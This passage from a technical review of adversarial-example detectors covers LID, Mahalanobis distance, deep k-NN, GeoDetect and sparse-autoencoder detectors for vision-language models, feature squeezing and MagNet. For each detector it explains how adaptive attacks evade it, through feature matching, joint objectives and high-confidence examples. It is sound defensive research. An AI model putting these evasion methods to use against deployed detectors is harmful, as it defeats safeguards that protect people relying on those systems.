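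The LID detector, when trained on examples from the C&W attack, had an AUC of 98.9% against that attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.8% for a combination of kernel density and dropout uncertainty. When LID was trained only on examples from the fast gradient method, its AUC against C&W was 93.3%.

### High-confidence examples against LID

Ma and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, adding a penalty for high LID to the C&W attack. It failed on every image when the detector used all layers, and on at least 95.7% of images when the detector used only the layer before the softmax. But the penalty covered only that layer, so the attack on the full detector didn't account for most of the detector's inputs.

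In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner took the failure as a sign that the search had got stuck. The attack could change the image by any amount, so a good enough search should always succeed, if only by reaching an ordinary image of another class. They traced the problem to the choice of neighbours. The gradient of LID is calculated with the current neighbours held fixed, but the neighbours change as the image moves, so following the gradient does not lead towards a better set of neighbours.

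They got past the detector without a joint attack. They made high-confidence adversarial examples for the classifier alone, with an L∞ budget of 0.015, or about 4/255. The classifier's accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector accepted 97% of the adversarial images, compared with 98% of unaltered ones. It therefore caught 3% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 2%, even though the attacker knew nothing about it. (The paper's summary of results lists an accuracy of 5% at a budget of 0.031 instead.)

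The detector was trained on low-confidence examples (C&W parameter κ = 0). Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tested whether training on high-confidence examples would help. They trained one detector for each of five κ values, and another on examples from all five. The table shows the share of C&W examples that each detector caught on CIFAR-10.

| κ of the attack | Detector trained on the same κ | Detector trained on all five values |
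|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.2% | 44.6% |
| 10 | 65.4% | 43.1% |
| 20 | 43.2% | 42.7% |
| 30 | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| 40 | 40.4% | 41.7% |

Training on the exact attack and confidence level was not enough for reliable detection, and mixing the confidence levels removed the detector's one good result. Lu and colleagues also tried EAD, an extension of the C&W attack that penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes as well as the L₂ distance. One version cut the detection rate to 42.9% even at κ = 0, although the detector had trained on the same attack. Lu and colleagues give no false positive rates, so it is hard to say how useful a detection rate of 40% is. The AUC was still about 83% at κ = 40, well above the 50% expected from guessing.

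They also made examples on one network and tested them on another. On MNIST at κ = 40, the second network misclassified 98% of the EAD examples and the detector caught 31%, leaving about 68% as undetected errors. On CIFAR-10, only about 19% became undetected errors, mainly because most of the examples didn't fool the second network.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner questioned whether a high LID is a property of all adversarial examples or a by-product of certain attacks. *GradID* (2025) instead measures the intrinsic dimension of the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights. It argues that this dimension should be lower for adversarial inputs because the loss changes sharply around them, which makes their gradients highly correlated.

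### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compare an image's activations with the average for each class, allowing for how much the activations normally vary. Let f(x) be the activations in one layer. From the N training images, of which N_c belong to class c, the defender computes a mean for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes:

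μ_c = (1/N_c) · Σ f(x), summed over the training images in class c

Σ̂ = (1/N) · Σ (f(x) − μ_c)(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ, summed over all training images, with c the class of each

The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

M(x) = − min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. An image that differs from its class mean by 2 in the first feature has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 2²/4 = 1, which is ordinary. An image that differs by 2 in the second has 2²/0.25 = 16, which is very unusual. The Euclidean distance is 2 in both cases.

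The method assumes that each class's activations follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. Lee and colleagues point out that such distributions give class probabilities of exactly the softmax form, so a softmax network's activations might be Gaussian too. Other distributions can give the same probabilities, however, so a softmax output does not prove that the activations are Gaussian. As experimental support, Lee and colleagues found that choosing the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the softmax layer.

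Before computing the score, the detector shifts every pixel by a small amount in the direction that raises M, which is meant to increase the gap between ordinary and abnormal inputs. It repeats the calculation at several layers and adds the scores with weights α₁, α₂ and so on:

final score = α₁M₁(x) + α₂M₂(x) + …

Logistic regression finds the weights and needs adversarial examples to train on. Lee and colleagues trained it either on the attack used in the test or only on the fast gradient sign method. They also tested LID on their own network, a 34-layer ResNet (a common type of convolutional network). The table gives AUCs on CIFAR-10, together with Ma and colleagues' results for LID on a smaller network. BIM, the basic iterative method, repeats the fast gradient step without PGD's random start.

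| Detector | C&W, trained on C&W | C&W, trained on fast gradient | BIM, trained on BIM | BIM, trained on fast gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID, 12-layer network (Ma and colleagues) | 98.9% | 93.3% | 99.8% | 91.6% |
| LID, ResNet (Lee and colleagues) | 82.2% | 77.5% | 96.3% | 95.4% |
| Mahalanobis, ResNet (Lee and colleagues) | 95.8% | 93.9% | 99.6% | 98.9% |

Training the Mahalanobis detector only on examples from the fast gradient method lowered its AUC only slightly, except against DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest boundary between classes, where AUC fell from 91.6% to 78.1%. LID's AUC against C&W was almost 17 points lower on the ResNet than on the smaller network, so a detector's result against a given attack may not carry over to another classifier.

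All four attacks in these experiments targeted only the classifier. A perfect-knowledge attacker would have an easier start than against LID, because the Mahalanobis distance to a fixed class mean is smooth and has a useful gradient. The classification result also helps the attacker, because if the nearest class mean usually predicts the label, moving an image's activations towards the target class's mean should both change the label and improve the image's detector score.

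### Deep k-nearest neighbours

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018), by Papernot and McDaniel, uses the labels of an input's neighbours instead of their distances. At each layer, the method finds the k training images whose activations are most similar to the input's. It then counts the neighbours, over all layers, whose label differs from a candidate label j. This count, α(x, j), is called the nonconformity.

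To judge whether a count is unusually high, the defender computes α for a calibration set of ordinary labelled images that the network did not see in training. The p-value of label j is the share of calibration images whose count is at least α(x, j). The method returns the label with the highest p-value, and that p-value is the input's credibility.

Suppose the network has three layers and k = 10. An ordinary 7 might have 28 neighbours labelled 7 and two labelled 1, so α(x, 7) = 2. If 400 of 1,000 calibration images have a count of 2 or more, its credibility is 0.4. Now suppose an attacker alters a 7 so that the network outputs 3:

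| Layer | Neighbours labelled 7 | Neighbours labelled 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0 |
| Second | 6 | 4 |
| Third | 0 | 10 |

The count is 14 for label 7 and 16 for label 3, so the method would return 7, the correct label. But if five calibration images have a count of 14 or more, the credibility is 0.005, and a defender who rejects images with low credibility would reject this one.

The intuition is that a misclassified image's nearest neighbours belong to its true class in the first layers and to another class by some later layer. To avoid low credibility, an attacker has to make the image resemble training images of the wrong class at every layer. Papernot and McDaniel expected this to be hard to do without altering the image's meaning, since the first layers respond to simple features.

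Unlike the LID and Mahalanobis detectors, this method needs no adversarial examples for training. A defender who rejects images with credibility below 0.05 should reject at most about 5% of ordinary images, provided they resemble the calibration set. The method barely changed the network's accuracy on ordinary images, which went from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 90.9% on SVHN.

Neighbours' labels have no useful gradient, because a small change to the image usually doesn't change any of them. This hinders simple attacks but doesn't make the method robust. In 2019, Sitawarin and Wagner published a way to attack nearest-neighbour classifiers by gradient descent and used it against deep k-nearest neighbours.

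### Matching another image's features

All these scores depend on the input only through its activations, and an attacker can exploit this without calculating any of them. The attacker picks an ordinary image g from the target class that the detector accepts, and looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖h(x′) − h(g)‖² subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε

where h is the activations in a chosen layer. If the match is exact, x′ has the same neighbours as g at the same distances, so it has the same LID and the same kernel density. It is equally far from every class mean, and its neighbours have the same labels. Later layers receive the same numbers as they would for g, so the classifier also returns the same label. The attack therefore meets both conditions with one smooth objective, and needs no weight λ and no gradient through the search for neighbours.

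*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* calls examples made this way feature adversaries, and cites them as a sign that learned representations are less robust than researchers had expected. Tramèr and colleagues' attack on a noise-based detector worked similarly, by matching logits.

In practice the match is only approximate, and some errors add more to the distance than others. In the example with variances of 4 and 0.25, an error of 0.5 in the first feature adds about 0.06 to the squared Mahalanobis distance from a class mean, if the rest of the image matches that mean. The same error in the second feature adds 1. An attacker who knows the covariance can weight the errors accordingly.

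Early layers are harder for an attacker to manipulate because their activations stay close to the pixel values. A small perturbation cannot make a truck's early activations match a cat's. How much this protects a detector depends on how well those layers distinguish adversarial images from ordinary ones. In Ma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, LID began to separate the two only in the last, fully connected layers. Lee and colleagues, however, often got better results from early layers than from the last one.

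An attacker doesn't have to match one particular image at every layer, though, as long as the statistics look normal. Kaya and colleagues' attack on set-level tests succeeded by matching only the overall distribution of activations at each layer. But its budget may not be enough against a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour detector, which judges each image separately.

### GeoDetect

*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies four of these scores to vision-language models. The scores are LID, Mahalanobis distance, kernel density, and the average distance to the k nearest neighbours (k-NN). Vision-language models place images and text in a shared feature space, so they can classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog", or find the caption that fits it best.

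The experiments covered two versions of CLIP, which has separate encoders for images and text, and two other models, ALBEF and TCL, which also combine the two inputs in a third encoder. The data included ImageNet and CIFAR-10 for classification, and Flickr30k and COCO, two collections of captioned photographs, for retrieval. The image attacks used an L∞ budget of 8/255.

Against attacks that ignored the detector, k-NN did very well on CLIP. With the ResNet version on ImageNet, it caught 95% of adversarial images while rejecting only 1.6% of ordinary ones. On ALBEF, when the attack targeted the combined image and text representation, catching 95% of adversarial images meant rejecting 93.6% of ordinary ones. The k-NN score uses only the image encoder's output, while the attack targeted a later stage. Mahalanobis distance did better against the same attack but still rejected 64.8% of ordinary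 images.

For the adaptive test, the attack subtracted 0.1 times the LID or k-NN score from its main objective. It calculated the score using a different batch of ordinary images from the one the detector used, so that it could not fit one set of neighbours. The table gives AUCs on Flickr30k for the attack on images alone.

| Model | k-NN, ordinary attack | k-NN, adaptive | LID, ordinary attack | LID, adaptive |
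|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet) | 100.0% | 67.8% | 98.5% | 83.8% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 100.0% | 61.2% | 99.4% | 31.6% |
| ALBEF | 99.8% | 51.4% | 95.0% | 71.8% |
| TCL | 96.1% | 51.3% | 90.9% | 77.2% |

On COCO the adaptive AUCs were higher, at 68% to 74% for k-NN and 84% to 93% for LID. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues conclude that GeoDetect remains robust and reliably distinguishes adversarial from clean samples in every model. The Flickr30k results contradict this, since two of the adaptive AUCs are about 51% and one is 31.6%.

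The attack was probably not the strongest possible either. On ALBEF, adapting the attack on the combined representation raised LID's AUC on Flickr30k from 74.3% to 89.8%, so an attacker would have done better with the original version. The detector also used smaller reference batches in the adaptive test, which may account for part of the difference. The attack used a single weight of 0.1, and an attacker could try others or average the gradient over many reference batches. The comparison omits Mahalanobis distance, which was the best score on ALBEF, as well as false positive rates and the share of adaptive attacks that still fooled the model. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also ran selective gradient descent and report that GeoDetect withstood it.

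*GeoDetect* supports its scores with a theorem that adversarial inputs lie farther, on average, from random ordinary inputs than unaltered inputs do. The theorem assumes that the attack pushes an input well off the surface where ordinary inputs lie. The paper justifies this assumption by modelling an attacker who tries to move as far as possible from the ordinary distribution, but an attacker who wants to avoid detection tries to stay close to it.

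Distance from the surface is not enough on its own, either. Suppose ordinary inputs lie evenly along a line from −10 to 10. An input at the end of the line has an average distance of 10 from the others, while an input one unit above the middle has an average distance of about 5.2.

### A detector based on a sparse autoencoder

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* looks for unusual features in a vision-language model instead of unusual distances. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features in a large dictionary. The paper's dictionary has 32,768 features, of which at most 64 are active for each image token, the model's unit for a small region of the picture.

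The defender runs 800 ordinary and 100 adversarial images through the model and gives each feature a score for each image. The score is the feature's strongest activation times the logarithm of one plus the number of tokens where the feature is active. The detector keeps the 256 features whose average score rises most on adversarial images. For a new image, it counts how many of these features are active per token, and rejects the image if the count is too high. The best version averages the counts from three layers, two in the image encoder and one that passes the encoder's output to the language model.

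The threshold for the 2% target false positive rate comes from only 100 ordinary images, so it depends on the few with the highest counts. Each test used 100 ordinary and 100 adversarial images. When the detector was set up and tested on images from the same dataset, the three-layer version caught 91% to 100% of attacks. Going by the reported precision, it wrongly rejected zero to five of the 100 ordinary images.

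The false positive rate was much less stable across datasets. With features and a threshold from medical images, the detector caught every example from FOA-Attack, a recent attack, on a set of natural photographs. But it also rejected about 22 of the 100 ordinary photographs, based on its precision of 81.9%. That is 11 times the target rate. A threshold based on ordinary images controls false positives only while later inputs resemble those images.

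Using several layers helped the detector recognise new attacks. After learning from an older attack, SSA-CWA, the detector caught 37% of FOA-Attack examples on the natural photographs when it used only the layer before the language model, and 98% when it used three layers. With only the first block of the image encoder, it caught 90%.

None of the attacks took the detector into account. The count has no useful gradient because a feature is either active or not. An attacker could instead lower the activations of the 256 features directly, or match the model's activations at the three layers to those of an ordinary image. The first block would probably be the hardest to match because it is so close to the pixels. A joint attack on all three layers would show how much the image has to change.

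## Comparing predictions before and after simplifying the input

A detector can also make a simplified copy of the input, run the classifier on both versions and compare the predictions. Adversarial perturbations are mostly fine detail, so simplifying the image may remove them and restore the original label. An ordinary image should get roughly the same prediction either way. The method works with an existing classifier and needs no adversarial examples for training.

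*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) proposed the best-known detector of this kind. Related designs add random noise to the image or rebuild it with an autoencoder. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector instead compares two classifiers' predictions on the same image.

### Three ways to squeeze an image

Xu and colleagues call each simplification a squeezer. The first reduces colour depth by rounding every colour value v, on a scale from 0 to 1, to one of 2ᵇ levels:

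squeezed v = round( v · (2ᵇ − 1) ) / (2ᵇ − 1)

With b = 3, values of 0.60 and 0.63 both become 0.571, so a change from one to the other disappears. But 0.65 becomes 0.714, so rounding can also enlarge a change, such as one from 0.63 to 0.65. With b = 1, every pixel becomes black or white. This suits MNIST, where most pixels are already close to 0 or 1 and a change of 0.3 rarely moves one past the cutoff of 0.5.

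The second squeezer is a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. Xu and colleagues take the higher of the two middle values when the window has an even number of pixels, so a 2×2 window containing 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0 gives 0.2, which removes the single bright pixel. The third squeezer, non-local smoothing, searches a larger area for patches that resemble the one around a pixel and averages them.

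Each squeezer works better against some perturbations than others. On MNIST, reducing colour depth to 1 bit restored the correct label for every example from the C&W L∞ attack, which changes many pixels moderately, but for none from the L₀ version, which changes a few pixels greatly. On CIFAR-10, a 2×2 median filter restored the correct label for at least 85% of the C&W L₀ examples, but it also lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images from 94.8% to 89.3%.

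### The score

Let p(x) be the list of class probabilities for an image x, and let T₁, T₂ and so on be the squeezers. The score is the largest L₁ distance, the sum of absolute differences, between the prediction on the original and the prediction on any squeezed copy:

s(x) = max over k of ‖p(x) − p(Tₖ(x))‖₁

It ranges from 0, for identical predictions, to 2, when the classifier is certain of a different class each time. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a cat so that a three-class model labels it a truck. The probabilities below are invented.

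| Version | Cat | Dog | Truck | L₁ distance from the unsqueezed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsqueezed | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.90 | – |
| Reduced colour depth | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.24 + 0.06 + 0.30 = 0.60 |
| Median filter | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.79 + 0.01 + 0.80 = 1.60 |
| Non-local smoothing | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.44 + 0.06 + 0.50 = 1.00 |

The score of 1.60 exceeds the threshold of 1.14, so the detector rejects the image. Neither reduced colour depth nor non-local smoothing alone would have caused a rejection.

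Xu and colleagues set the threshold from ordinary images, aiming to reject no more than 5% of them. This gave thresholds of 0.0029 on MNIST, 1.14 on CIFAR-10 and 1.21 on ImageNet. The thresholds for photographs are much higher because squeezing changes many predictions on them, while it hardly affects predictions on ordinary digits. Suppose the classifier gives a CIFAR-10 image a 75% probability of being a truck and 25% of being a cat, but gives the squeezed copy 20% for truck and 80% for cat. The detector would still accept the image, because the distance between the two predictions is only 1.10.

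### Detection rates against existing attacks

Xu and colleagues tested eleven attacks, none of which was designed to evade the detector. They ran the targeted attacks with two choices of target class, so the table gives a range where the two results differ. The detector for MNIST used 1-bit colour and a median filter, and the other two detectors used 5-bit colour, a median filter and non-local smoothing.

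| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 100% | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| BIM | 97.9% | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | – | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| C&W L∞ | 100% | 98.1–100% | 97.9–100% |
| C&W L₂ | 100% | 100% | 91.5–100% |
| C&W L₀ | 91.1–93.8% | 98.1–100% | 98.2–100% |
| JSMA | 100% | 83.7–88.5% | – |
| All successful examples | 98.2% | 84.5% | 85.9% |
| False positive rate | 4.0% | 4.9% | 8.3% |

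On the colour datasets, the detector did worst against the two simplest attacks. Xu and colleagues suspected this was because those attacks make larger changes than C&W, and the squeezers are best at removing small changes. If so, an attacker could evade the detector by making the C&W changes larger.

### Agreement as one more condition

To get past feature squeezing, an attacker needs an image with the wrong label whose squeezed copies get nearly the same prediction. One way to search for it is to include every copy in the C&W attack and minimise

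‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · Σ ℓ(Tₖ(x′)), summed over every squeezer and the unsqueezed image

where ℓ is the usual C&W term for the target class. Lowering the classifier's loss and lowering the detector's score often pull an attack in different directions, but here they largely coincide. If the classifier is confident of the target class on every copy, the predictions automatically agree.

Suppose there are ten classes and the target's logit leads every other logit by at least 9 on every copy. Each other class then has a probability of at most e⁻⁹, or about 0.00012, and the nine probabilities add up to at most about 0.0011. Two such predictions can differ by at most twice that, or about 0.0022, which is below even the strict MNIST threshold.

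Carlini and Wagner had already bypassed a simpler filter in much the same way. Li and Li, who also proposed the chain of PCA checks, replaced each pixel with the mean of the 3×3 block around it before classification. This blur undid about 80% of low-confidence C&W examples. But a convolutional layer can compute the same mean by giving each of the nine pixels a weight of 1/9, so the blur and the classifier together form an ordinary network with one extra layer at the front. Carlini and Wagner attacked that network and needed no larger changes to the images than they had without the blur.

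### Joint attacks on feature squeezing

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the squeezers separately and then the detector that combines them. For the combined detector, they ran the C&W attack on the unsqueezed and median-filtered images together. Rounding has no useful gradient, so they left reduced colour depth out of the gradient calculation. Instead, they restarted the search from several random points and kept only images that also passed the colour check. The table gives mean L₂ distances for untargeted attacks, all of which succeeded on every image.

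| Defense | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Reduced colour depth | 3.86 (1 bit) | 0.945 (3 bits) |
| 2×2 median filter | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

The median filter added almost no protection, and a 5×5 filter on MNIST made the attack easier, with a mean distance of 0.61. On CIFAR-10, evading the combined detector took the equivalent of changing every colour value by about 3 of its 255 steps. The altered images had a lower average score (0.168) than the originals (0.225), so by the detector's measure they were more normal.

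The CIFAR-10 figure for how much an image must change to fool the colour-depth squeezer is probably too high. An image that gets past the combined detector will normally keep its wrong label after colour reduction, so it should also get past that squeezer alone. Yet He and colleagues needed larger changes to fool the single squeezer than to fool the combination, so their search without gradients must have missed adversarial images closer to the originals.

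Xu and colleagues reran the attack on their own MNIST detector, whose threshold of 0.0029 was about a hundred times stricter than the one He and colleagues had used. The untargeted attack succeeded on 68% of images. Targeted attacks succeeded on 44% when the target was the next digit and 24% when it was the least likely class.

They also objected that the attack could change any pixel by any amount, and that many of the resulting digits looked suspicious or unrecognisable. When they clipped the changes to 0.3 per pixel, the attack's success rate fell to 1% or less. If they clipped finished examples, this is weak evidence about an attack that searches within the limit from the start.

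They proposed varying the black-and-white cutoff at random around 0.5 as a countermeasure. This reduced the success rates of the three kinds of attack to 17.0%, 16.2% and 7.6%, but the rates rose again to 46.5%, 34.5% and 28.5% when the attacks accounted for cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together. The last figure is higher than the 24% for the original attack against a fixed cutoff, so the original attack evidently missed some adversarial examples.

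### Stronger versions of standard attacks

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, confirmed this without a joint attack. They used the same classifiers, squeezers and thresholds as Xu and colleagues, but raised the confidence parameter κ of the C&W attack and its extension EAD. The original tests used κ = 10. The table shows the share of 100 images on which each attack fooled both the classifier and the detector, with the mean L₂ distance in brackets.

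| Dataset | Attack | κ | Untargeted | Least likely class as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | C&W | 10 | 0% (1.96) | 0% (3.21) |
| | C&W | 40 | 87% (3.59) | 100% (5.72) |
| | EAD | 10 | 24% (2.29) | 7% (3.48) |
| | EAD | 40 | 97% (3.80) | 100% (5.53) |
| CIFAR-10 | C&W | 10 | 32% (0.27) | 0% (0.45) |
| | C&W | 50 | 96% (1.42) | 94% (2.13) |
| | EAD | 10 | 46% (0.38) | 0% (0.60) |
| | EAD | 50 | 94% (1.55) | 90% (2.30) |

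An attack that did not use the detector's gradients reached the least likely class every time on MNIST, compared with 24% of the time for the joint attack in Xu and colleagues' test. The attacker still needs a way to learn that κ = 10 is too low, such as access to the detector or repeated attempts.

Sharma and Chen describe the distortion as minimal, which is fairer for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST. An L₂ distance of 1.42 on CIFAR-10 equals changing every colour value by about 6.5 steps out of 255. On MNIST, an L₂ distance of 3.8 is about where Carlini and Wagner thought people begin to notice changes. Untargeted BIM also reached 100% success on both datasets, but on MNIST it needed an L∞ budget of 0.9, which Sharma and Chen acknowledge clearly distorted the digits. Squeezing seems to force an attacker to make larger changes to black-and-white digits, but the evidence that it has a useful effect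 on photographs is much weaker.

### Combinations of weak detectors

Feature squeezing combines weak tests so that each might catch what the others miss. He et al. examined two other combinations to see whether combining weak tests works in general.

The first, by Abbasi and Gagné, uses a generalist classifier trained on every class and two specialists per class. One specialist learns the classes that attacks most often confuse with that class, and the other learns the rest. The system treats an input as suspicious when too few classifiers agree on its label. He et al. attacked it by adding up the C&W losses of the generalist and every specialist trained on the target class. On MNIST, they obtained unanimous agreement on the wrong label for every image, at a mean L₂ distance of 2.50. They report this as 81% more than for a single classifier, but that baseline appears to be the 1.38 for untargeted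 attacks, so part of the increase probably comes from having to reach a chosen label.

The second combination joined three detectors that nobody had designed to work together: Gong and colleagues' separate network, Metzen and colleagues' detector on inner layers, and Feinman and colleagues' kernel density score. The system rejected an image if any of the three did. He and colleagues used the highest of the three detector outputs as the detector's logit in Carlini and Wagner's combined function G. Their attack on CIFAR-10 again succeeded on every image. The mean distance rose from 0.11 to 0.18, which is still less than the distance produced by changing every colour value by one step out of 255.

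They suggest that combining the detectors helped so little because an example that evades one often evades the others:

| Attack designed to evade | Also evades Gong | Also evades Metzen | Also evades kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | – | 92% |
| Kernel density | 21% | 18% | – |

Kernel density added little to the other two detectors, but those two caught most examples designed to evade only kernel density. Transfer therefore explains only part of the result. A joint attack doesn't rely on transfer, because it searches directly for an image that all three detectors accept. Adding a detector helps substantially only if evading it makes the others harder to evade, and the small increase in distance suggests that these three had very little of that effect on each other.

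Later work returned to the idea with more image transformations. *ATHENA* (2020) found it difficult to choose two or three that worked against every kind of attack, and proposed training many classifiers, each on differently transformed images, and combining their predictions. The method aims to label adversarial examples correctly rather than reject them. An attacker who knows the classifiers can still add up their losses, though this takes more computation as the number of classifiers grows.

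### Adaptive noise reduction

A fixed squeezer can be too strong for one image and too weak for another. Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, chose the amount of simplification from each image's entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels with brightness i. A blank image has an entropy of 0, and one that uses all 256 levels equally has an entropy of 8. Below 4, the detector rounds the image to two levels; between 4 and 5, to four. Above 5, it rounds to six levels and also smooths the result, keeping whichever of the rounded and smoothed values is closer to each original pixel. It rejects the image if the simplified copy gets a different label, so there is no score threshold to set.

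Liang and colleagues chose these settings using only fast gradient sign examples. The detector caught 95.0% of 21,673 adversarial examples from several attacks and wrongly rejected 2.1% of ordinary images. Most of the test images were MNIST digits, though, which kept the average false positive rate low. In one ImageNet test, the detector rejected about 9% of ordinary photographs.

The C&W tests used κ values of at most 4. On MNIST, detection fell from 98.9% at κ = 0 to 96.4% at κ = 4, and Sharma and Chen's results suggest it would fall much further at κ = 20 or 40.

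Liang and colleagues also tested the detector against an attacker who knew about it. They modified the C&W attack to accept only images that kept the same wrong label after simplification, and it succeeded on 67.4% of 1,000 MNIST digits. They presented this as a marked improvement on earlier detectors, which such attacks had evaded almost every time.

But the modification seems to have checked each candidate without giving the search a gradient through the filter, so many of the failures may be due to the search. Ordinary digits generally have low entropy, and for low-entropy images the filter is nearly the same as 1-bit colour reduction. He et al. beat a detector that combined 1-bit colour reduction with a median filter, and their attack succeeded on every digit, though with large changes. A fairer test would use BPDA to get a gradient through the rounding step. The attacker could also try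 to raise an image's entropy so that the detector rounds it less coarsely.

### Feature squeezing in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still mention feature squeezing, often as a baseline for newer methods. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats the original claim of high accuracy with few false positives. *Protego* (2025), which proposes a detector for vision transformers, instead groups feature squeezing with LID among methods that generalise poorly and struggle against adaptive attacks.

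*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) uses a reduced version of this method as a baseline. It has only a 2×2 median filter, and its threshold is set for a 20% false positive rate, four times the original target. *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to models that answer questions about images. Its score measures how much the correctness of the answer changes after the image is transformed. The score is useful for comparing attacks in an experiment, but calculating it requires the correct answer, which a working system would not have.

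These uses give no reason to revise the 2017 and 2018 results. Revising them would require a squeezing detector that withstands both high-confidence adversarial examples and a joint attack with a usable gradient through every squeezer, preferably in tests on photographs.

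## Reconstruction error and likelihood under a generative model

A generative model learns what natural images look like, whereas rounding and median filters simplify every image in the same way. A detector can use the model to judge how natural an input is. If adversarial perturbations move an image out of the region where natural images lie (often called the data manifold), a model trained only on natural images should reconstruct that image badly or give it a low probability.

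### MagNet

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) gives two reasons why classifiers mislabel adversarial examples. Some examples lie far from natural data, and an ordinary classifier cannot reject them. Others lie close to natural data, where the classifier generalises poorly. MagNet uses detectors to reject the distant examples and a "reformer" to repair the close ones.

Both rely on autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it, which Meng and Chen trained on ordinary images only. One kind of detector measures the reconstruction error

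E(x) = ‖x − AE(x)‖

where AE(x) is the rebuilt image and the distance is L₂ or L₁. Suppose a four-pixel image (0, 1, 1, 0) comes back as (0.05, 0.95, 0.9, 0.1). Its L₁ error is 0.30. If an altered version (0.3, 0.8, 1, 0.2) comes back as (0.05, 0.95, 0.95, 0.1), its error is 0.55, because the autoencoder has undone much of the change. An autoencoder that copied its input perfectly would copy the perturbation too, and the error would be zero for both.

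The other kind of detector compares the classifier's predictions on x and AE(x), much as feature squeezing compares predictions on an image and its squeezed copy. It measures the difference between two lists of class probabilities, P and Q, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ/Mᵢ), where M = ½ (P + Q)

When the classifier is confident, this divergence is tiny even if the logits have changed a lot. Suppose there are two classes, and the gap between their logits is 20 for the input and 10 for the rebuilt image. Both predictions are almost exactly 100%, and the divergence is about 0.00002. MagNet therefore divides the logits by a constant T before applying the softmax. With T = 10, the gaps become 2 and 1, the predictions become 88% and 73%, and the divergence rises to about 0.018.

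If every detector accepts the input, the classifier labels AE(x) instead of x. The table shows MagNet's results against C&W attacks that targeted only the classifier and reduced its accuracy to zero when it was undefended. A rejection counts as a correct answer.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| C&W L₂ | 99.5% | 93.7% |
| C&W L∞ | 99.8% | 83.0% |
| C&W L₀ | 92.0% | 77.5% |

Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. Some of the other tests were very easy. When Meng and Chen ran the fast gradient sign method on MNIST with ε = 0.005 and 0.01, the undefended classifier still labelled 96.8% and 91.1% of the images correctly.

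Unlike feature squeezing, MagNet remained effective when Meng and Chen raised the C&W confidence parameter κ, which they set as high as 100 on CIFAR-10. The reformer repaired most low-confidence examples, and the detectors caught most high-confidence ones, which lie further from natural data. MagNet was weakest at intermediate confidence, but its accuracy stayed above 80%.

### Choosing an autoencoder at random

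Meng and Chen acknowledged that MagNet fails against a perfect-knowledge attacker. When they ran the C&W attack on the classifier and reformer together, it succeeded every time. They doubted that any defense could prevent this and proposed keeping part of the system secret instead, as cryptography does with keys. The defender trains several autoencoders, with a penalty for similar outputs, and picks one at random for each input.

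They tested this on CIFAR-10 with eight autoencoders. Accuracy was about 0% when the defender used the autoencoder the attacker had targeted, and over 90% when the defender used any other. When the defender chose at random, accuracy was about 81%, roughly what a one-in-eight chance of a match would give.

The test covered only the reformer, because the standard C&W attack could not handle separate detectors. It also used κ = 0, which gives examples that transfer poorly. Each attack targeted a single autoencoder, although an attacker who knows that the defender picks one at random would target many.

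Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, did this without seeing the defender's autoencoders at all. They trained 32 of their own and minimised

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c₁ · Σ ℓ(Rⱼ(x′)) + c₂ · Σ max(Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0)

Here Rⱼ is the jth reformer, Dⱼ is the jth detector's score and τⱼ is its threshold. The usual C&W term for the target label, ℓ, is computed on the reformed image. To help the examples transfer, they set κ to 1 instead of 0 and used stricter thresholds than the real defender, rejecting 1% of ordinary images instead of 0.1%.

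| Dataset | Success against MagNet | Mean L₂ distance without MagNet | With MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |

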